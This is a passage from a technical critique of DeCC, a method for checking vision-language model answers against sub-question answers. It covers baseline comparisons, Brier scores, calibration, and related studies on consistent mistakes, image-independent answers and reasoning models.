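The way Yang and colleagues set the thresholds probably favoured the baselines. For perplexity and paraphrasing, the Brier scores in the main results match those of the best settings in the tuning tables on every dataset, so the team apparently chose these settings on the same questions used for the final scores. Whitehead and colleagues chose theirs on separate validation data. DeCC has no threshold to tune, so its lead over these baselines might be larger on new questions. But the headline comparison uses the best of five DeCC variants, chosen after the results were known, which favours DeCC in the same way.

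The researchers may also have stopped looking for a perplexity threshold too early. The best value for InternVL was 1.40, the highest they tried, and the score was still improving, from 28.4 at 1.30 to 28.1 at 1.35 and 27.6 at 1.40. A slightly higher threshold could have erased DeCC's lead of 0.8 points. It could not have improved the score indefinitely, since a very high threshold trusts every answer and would score 31.9. LLaVA's best threshold, 1.25, was also the highest tried, but there the curve had flattened out at about 37.5, far behind DeCC. (The appendix lists 1.10 for LLaVA and 1.25 for Idefics2, but the scores in the main results belong to 1.25 for LLaVA and 1.10 for Idefics2.)

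### Comparison with a rule that ignores the answers

A low Brier score is easy to get on a dataset where a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so it is useful to compare DeCC with a rule that doesn't depend on individual answers. This rule labels every answer in a dataset reliable if the model is right more than half the time, and unreliable otherwise. On A-OKVQA, for example, InternVL is right 88.5% of the time, so the rule labels every answer reliable and 11.5% of its labels are wrong. The VLM check does slightly worse, at 11.9%.

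The table compares mean Brier scores. The first three rows are arithmetic on the paper's tables.

| Rule | LLaVA | Idefics2 | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every answer | 47.5 | 42.8 | 31.9 |
| Trust all or none, by dataset | 33.7 | 34.4 | 29.7 |
| Perplexity, best threshold for each dataset | 35.3 | 30.5 | 27.2 |
| Best baseline in the paper | 34.3 | 35.6 | 27.6 |
| DeCC, combined rule | 31.4 | 30.5 | 29.1 |
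| DeCC, best variant | 31.3 | 30.5 | 26.8 |

The best baselines do worse than the all-or-none rule on LLaVA and Idefics2. DeCC's best variants beat that rule on all three models, but only by 2 to 4 points. The combined rule also beats it on all three, though by just 0.6 points on InternVL. If the all-or-none rule had used the printed accuracies, it would have scored 36.3, 32.6 and 30.0, and DeCC's best variants would still have beaten it.

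The all-or-none rule has an advantage over DeCC because it uses labelled questions to find out whether a model is right more than half the time. A few dozen may be enough when accuracy is far from 50%, but several hundred may be needed when it is close to 50%. Without any labels, the natural alternative is to trust every answer, and the combined rule beats that by 16 points on LLaVA, 12 on Idefics2 and 3 on InternVL.

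Perplexity also does better when labels are available to set its threshold. Yang and colleagues used one threshold per model for all six datasets. This worked badly for Idefics2 on SNLI-VE, where perplexity scored 59.7, worse than the 39.7 from trusting no answers. With the best threshold for each dataset, perplexity on Idefics2 averages 30.5, the same as the combined rule. That average is somewhat optimistic because it uses thresholds chosen on the test questions. Even so, it suggests that much of DeCC's largest gain comes from not needing a threshold that suits every dataset. Someone with labelled questions from the intended use might do as well with perplexity as with DeCC on Idefics2, using a small fraction of the computation.

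DeCC beats the all-or-none rule mainly where a model is right about half the time. On MathVista, where InternVL's accuracy is 55.2%, the VLM check scores 23.8 and the all-or-none rule 44.8 (lower is better). Over the other five datasets, the VLM check is slightly worse than the rule. With LLaVA, the two-round LLM check beats the rule by 13 points on SNLI-VE and 9 on VCR, where accuracy is below 60%. It does worse than the rule on MMMU and MathVista, where LLaVA is usually wrong and trusting none of its answers already scores well.

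DeCC's verdicts can be useful even when it beats the all-or-none rule by only a narrow margin. When the rule trusts a dataset, it accepts every wrong answer in it, whereas DeCC may reject many of them along with some right ones. At a cost of 1, those gains and losses can cancel out, as in the example of the 100 answers. At a cost of 10, a filter that rejected most of the wrong answers would score far higher than the rule, but calculating DeCC's score at that cost requires the numbers of right and wrong answers it trusted.

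## When agreement between answers fails to show that an answer is right

DeCC marks a wrong answer as reliable when the reasoned answers repeat its mistake, and a right answer as unreliable when the sub-questions lead to a different answer. Several 2026 studies of other methods help explain both problems.

### Mistakes that stay the same

Khanbayov and Kurban studied repeated mistakes using charts, whose underlying data give an exact answer to each question. They redrew every chart in eight styles and checked whether the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept giving the same answer. On 97 of 900 questions, its answers were stable across the styles but wrong. A method that judges reliability by this stability would mark all of these answers as reliable.

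They propose editing the data instead of the style. If the data double, for example, the model's reading of a bar should double too. Let *a* be the correct answer, *e*(*a*) the model's answer, and φ the change that the edit makes to the correct answer. A mistake stays hidden exactly when

$$e(\varphi(a))=\varphi(e(a))$$

Changing the style doesn't change the correct answer, so φ(*a*) = *a*, and the equation holds for every misreading that doesn't depend on style.

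Suppose a model reads every bar 5 units too high, reporting 15 for a bar of 10. Doubling the data exposes the mistake, because the model's answer should double to 30 but is 25. Adding 10 to the data would not expose it, because the answer rises from 15 to 25 as expected. Addition does expose a model that reads every bar 50% too high, which doubling misses. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that using both kinds of edit exposes every error of the form *e*(*a*) = α*a* + β, but this guarantee does not cover other errors. Among 200 wrong answers they sorted by hand, their test caught 92% of the errors of this form but only about 30% of those where the model had mixed up labels.

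They then set each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 14% of right answers. At that setting, data editing was the best method and caught 53.6% of the 97 stable mistakes, while the model's token probabilities caught 25.8%. Self-consistency over eight sampled answers caught 9 of the 39 mistakes they tested it on. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, caught 10 of the same 39.

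Khanbayov and Kurban cite DeCC but do not test it, and their theorem does not directly apply to it. DeCC changes the question but not the picture, so there is no φ. We can't calculate the right reply to "Is there a whiteboard in the image?" from the direct answer "class". The theorem also assumes that the model makes the same error before and after the edit. A VLM may misread a picture when answering a hard question but read it correctly when answering an easier one, and DeCC relies on this difference.

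DeCC misses a wrong answer when the model's replies to the sub-questions are also wrong and lead to that same answer. Suppose a chart has bars of 10 and 20, and the question asks for their sum. A model that reads each bar 5 units too high replies 15 and 25 to the sub-questions, and both answers reasoned from those replies are 40. If the model's direct answer was also 40, DeCC marks that answer as reliable. If the model had instead read the bars correctly but added them wrongly, the sub-questions would probably have exposed the error. DeCC therefore probably catches more errors of reasoning than of perception, but the paper's experiments do not separate the two.

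### Agreement without the image

A model can also be consistent because it doesn't use the picture. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, asked medical VLMs yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then reworded the questions, and finally removed the X-rays. On the PadChest dataset, LLaVA-Rad changed its answer under rewording for only 1.5% of questions. For the other 98.5%, it also gave the same answer without the X-ray. It was still right 83% of the time, because the correct answer to 81% of the questions was "yes".

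A model that would guess "yes" may also see the finding and say "yes", so an unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the image. The researchers therefore call their measure an upper bound. They also replaced the images with random others, and 78% to 97% of the answers in this group stayed the same.

They report a strong negative correlation (−0.89) between how often a model changes its answers under rewording and how many of its answers are consistent but independent of the image. Part of the correlation follows from the definitions, because a model that changes 82% of its answers can have at most 18% in that group. Looking only at consistent answers removes this effect. On a balanced set of 98 questions, 45% of the original MedGemma-4B's consistent answers were the same without the image, compared with 73% after light training for consistency and 82% after heavier training.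 The concern therefore still applies, at least for this model. The same researchers found a similar pattern in *PSF-Med* (2026). MedGemma-27B changed its answers about half as often as MedGemma-4B under rewording (9.4% against 18.2%) but kept more of them when the image was missing (85.0% against 66.4%).

DeCC could fail in this way if a VLM also answers the sub-questions from learned patterns rather than the image. The LLM check would not help, because the LLM has to take the replies as given. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend asking each question again without the image, which DeCC could also do. If the direct answer and all the replies stay the same without the image, their agreement is poor evidence that the VLM interpreted the image correctly.

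### Sub-questions that mislead

Before DeCC, Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues found in *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA* (2023) that sub-questions can make answers worse. They had the VLM BLIP-2 write a sub-question, answer it and then answer the original question again. On A-OKVQA, the larger of two versions corrected 14% of its wrong answers but made 26% of its right ones wrong. It had first answered 53% of the questions correctly, so its accuracy fell by about 7 points. Using sub-questions only when the model had low confidence in its first answer worked better, but even with the best confidence threshold the gain on A-OKVQA was under 2 points.

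Sub-questions written by people helped much more. On a set of 22,000 reasoning questions, the smaller BLIP-2 was right 79% of the time without help and 84% when it answered these sub-questions itself. When it was also given human answers to them, it reached 89%, so it lost about half of the possible gain by relying on its own answers.

An answer can also change for no good reason. On a yes-or-no version of Winoground, sub-questions from a very small language model raised BLIP-2's accuracy from 46.5% to 68.6%, although many of the small models' sub-questions were gibberish. So when DeCC finds a conflict between answers, the sub-questions may not have revealed anything about the picture.

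Still, a decomposition that lowers accuracy can be useful for checking answers. DeCC never replaces the direct answer, and it benefits whenever decomposition changes a wrong answer to a different one, even if the new answer is also wrong. Accuracy results don't count changes from one wrong answer to another. Amjith, for example, compared an untrained model that answered 500 A-OKVQA questions directly with a version trained to ask itself sub-questions. The trained model got 69 questions right that the untrained model had got wrong, and got 42 wrong that the untrained model had got right.

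Suppose one used the trained model to check the untrained one, which was right on 234 questions. The check would pass 192 of those right answers and reject 42. It would also reject the 69 wrong answers that the trained model corrected. That leaves 197 questions on which both models were wrong. If they always gave the same wrong answer, only 49% of the answers that passed would be right, and if they never did, all of them would be. The gains and losses in accuracy therefore reveal very little about how well the check works. (Nor do they isolate the effect of sub-questions, because a model that had the same kind of training but answered directly improved almost as much.)

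Amjith also found sub-questions that, like the one about the children in the park, only reworded the original question. For "What sport is being played?", the model generated "What activity are the people doing?" and "What game is this?"

Vision-language models (VLMs) often answer a question correctly but get simpler questions about the same image wrong. In *Measuring and Improving Complex-Atomic Answer Consistency in Endoscopic VQA*, Liu, Zhao and Yue (2026) gave 11 VLMs 12,000 questions about images from inside the digestive tract, along with simpler questions about the same images. They measured the share of each model's right answers that came with at least one wrong answer to a simpler question. This share was 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, 22.1% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for LLaVA-Med, the worst of the 11. On a second set of questions, Claude Opus 4.7's share rose to 33.5%, while no other model's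 moved by more than 6 points, so 12.5% may not be typical of Claude Opus 4.7.

These figures do not measure how often DeCC would reject right answers. A wrong reply may not affect the conclusion, as when a model reads two bars 5 units too high and still gets the difference between them right. About two-thirds of the 12,000 questions also have only one simple counterpart, which can be little more than a rewording. For example, one question asks how many polyps are present in the gastrointestinal tract shown, and its counterpart asks how many polyps are in the image.

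The same team tested a method similar to DeCC on four models, including Qwen3-VL-8B from 2025. Each model answered a question directly, then answered simpler sub-questions and used those answers to revise its first answer. It abstained if it judged that the revised answer did not fit its answers to the sub-questions. Unlike DeCC, this method takes its sub-questions from the dataset, uses no second model and judges the revised answer.

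On average, the models answered 75.9% of the questions and got 71.0% of those right. When they answered every question directly, they got 63.3% right. Without the simple answers to help them decide whether to answer, they answered 84.5% and got 66.8% of those right. The published figures for each model also give the split between right and wrong answers, which is missing for DeCC. Wrong answers fell from 37% of all questions to 21%, while right answers fell from 63% to 54%. Comparing an answer with simpler ones therefore still helped with newer models, even though 29% of the answers they gave were wrong.

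### From a verdict to a probability

An answer that DeCC marks as reliable (a verdict of 1) can still be wrong. Users can estimate how likely it is to be right by running DeCC on questions with known answers. Suppose they test 400 questions. DeCC marks 300 answers as reliable, of which 240 are right, and 100 as unreliable, of which 35 are right. A new answer then has an estimated 80% chance of being right if DeCC marks it as reliable, and a 35% chance if DeCC marks it as unreliable. The 95% margins of error are about 5 and 9 percentage points.

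These probabilities also improve the Brier score. The bare verdicts are wrong for 60 + 35 of the 400 answers, a score of 23.8%. Replacing them with 0.80 and 0.35 lowers it to

$$\frac{300\times0.8\times0.2+100\times0.35\times0.65}{400}\approx 17.7\%$$

The probabilities can also help people decide whether to trust an answer. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth trusting only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than four times the benefit of a right one. One could get finer grades by measuring accuracy separately for answers that pass both checks, only the VLM check, only the LLM check, or neither. But the results would apply only to similar questions, and measuring accuracy requires labels, which DeCC otherwise doesn't need.

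Calibration is often measured by expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Yang and colleagues did not use it because their scores have no values between 0 and 1. It is in fact possible to calculate ECE for such scores, but it adds nothing. If *n*₁ answers have a verdict of 1 and *n*₀ a verdict of 0, with accuracies acc₁ and acc₀, then

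$$\mathrm{ECE}=\frac{n_1}{N}(1-\mathrm{acc}_1)+\frac{n_0}{N}\,\mathrm{acc}_0$$

This is the share of wrong verdicts, which is also the Brier score. Once we convert the verdicts to probabilities, ECE would be zero on the labelled questions even if DeCC's verdicts were random, so ECE could not show whether the verdicts were useful.

Another method, TACO, produces graded scores from the start. Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2026) present it in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*. TACO splits an answer into small claims and turns each into a yes-or-no question. The VLM answers several paraphrases of each question. Self-consistency is the share of these answers that agree with the majority, and self-confidence also weights each agreeing answer by its probability. If four of five answers are "yes", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, self-consistency is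 0.80 and self-confidence is 3.2 / 5 = 0.64. A language model then uses the more confident answers to correct the original response.

Self-confidence did better than self-consistency in every comparison on POPE, which tests whether VLMs report objects that aren't there, but only by 0.1 to 1.4 points of accuracy. The researchers say TACO improves calibration, but their main results are accuracies and hallucination rates, which don't measure it. With CogVLM2, one of their two main models, TACO sometimes did worse on POPE than direct answers.

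### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes how well existing signals work. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured how well different signals rank right answers above wrong ones. On their main scale, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista.

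| | Direct answer | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Perplexity | 0.41 | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is correct | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Reasoning made the model more accurate but made perplexity useless. Welch and colleagues explain that the model reaches an answer during its reasoning, so the words of its final answer are highly predictable whether or not the answer is right. To test this on another dataset, OK-VQA, they hid every mention of the answer in the written reasoning. The ranking score for the answer's total probability rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21.

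*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) found the same collapse with a related signal, the entropy of the answer's token probabilities. This entropy separated hallucinations from correct answers well in the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B but no better than chance in the reasoning version. It was still somewhat useful in another reasoning model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Agreement between sampled answers is not always reliable either. On a test of recognising pet breeds, its score fell from 0.53 to 0.26 when Welch and colleagues prompted the model to reason.

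These findings also help explain why TACO did better with probabilities than with agreement alone. Its VLMs gave short yes-or-no answers without written reasoning, and probabilities often work well for such answers.

DeCC avoids this problem because it does not use token probabilities. But it was designed to compare an answer given without explicit steps with one built from sub-questions. A reasoning model may already split the question into steps before giving its "direct" answer, which makes the two routes more alike and more likely to share mistakes. Turning the reasoning off would keep the routes distinct, but DeCC would then evaluate a different and often worse answer from the one the user receives. The second round might add to the problem, because the candidate model's input includes its earlier replies and it may repeat them.

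The results for sampled answers are more encouraging for methods that compare answers, but they also set a higher standard for DeCC. Yang and colleagues compared DeCC with agreement across paraphrases, not across repeated samples. Sampling ten answers is an obvious baseline for a reasoning model. It needs no decomposer or second model, though ten rounds of reasoning take a lot of compute.

### Longer answers

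DeCC's string matching suits only multiple-choice or very short answers, although Yang and colleagues describe the method as task-agnostic. Wording can cause problems even in short answers. Amjith's model often gave the right idea in reply to a sub-question but then phrased its final answer in a way that the scoring did not accept.

A language model could judge whether two answers mean the same, but it might add its own errors. A single verdict would still be too crude for a long description that is right about some things and wrong about others. TACO checks each claim separately, which seems better suited to such descriptions. On AMBER, a test of image descriptions, it reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with hallucinations from 49.5% to about 29%, while the share of real objects that the descriptions covered fell only from 51% to about 49%.

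Yang and colleagues do not list answer length among DeCC's limitations, although it matters to people who use VLMs for open-ended descriptions.
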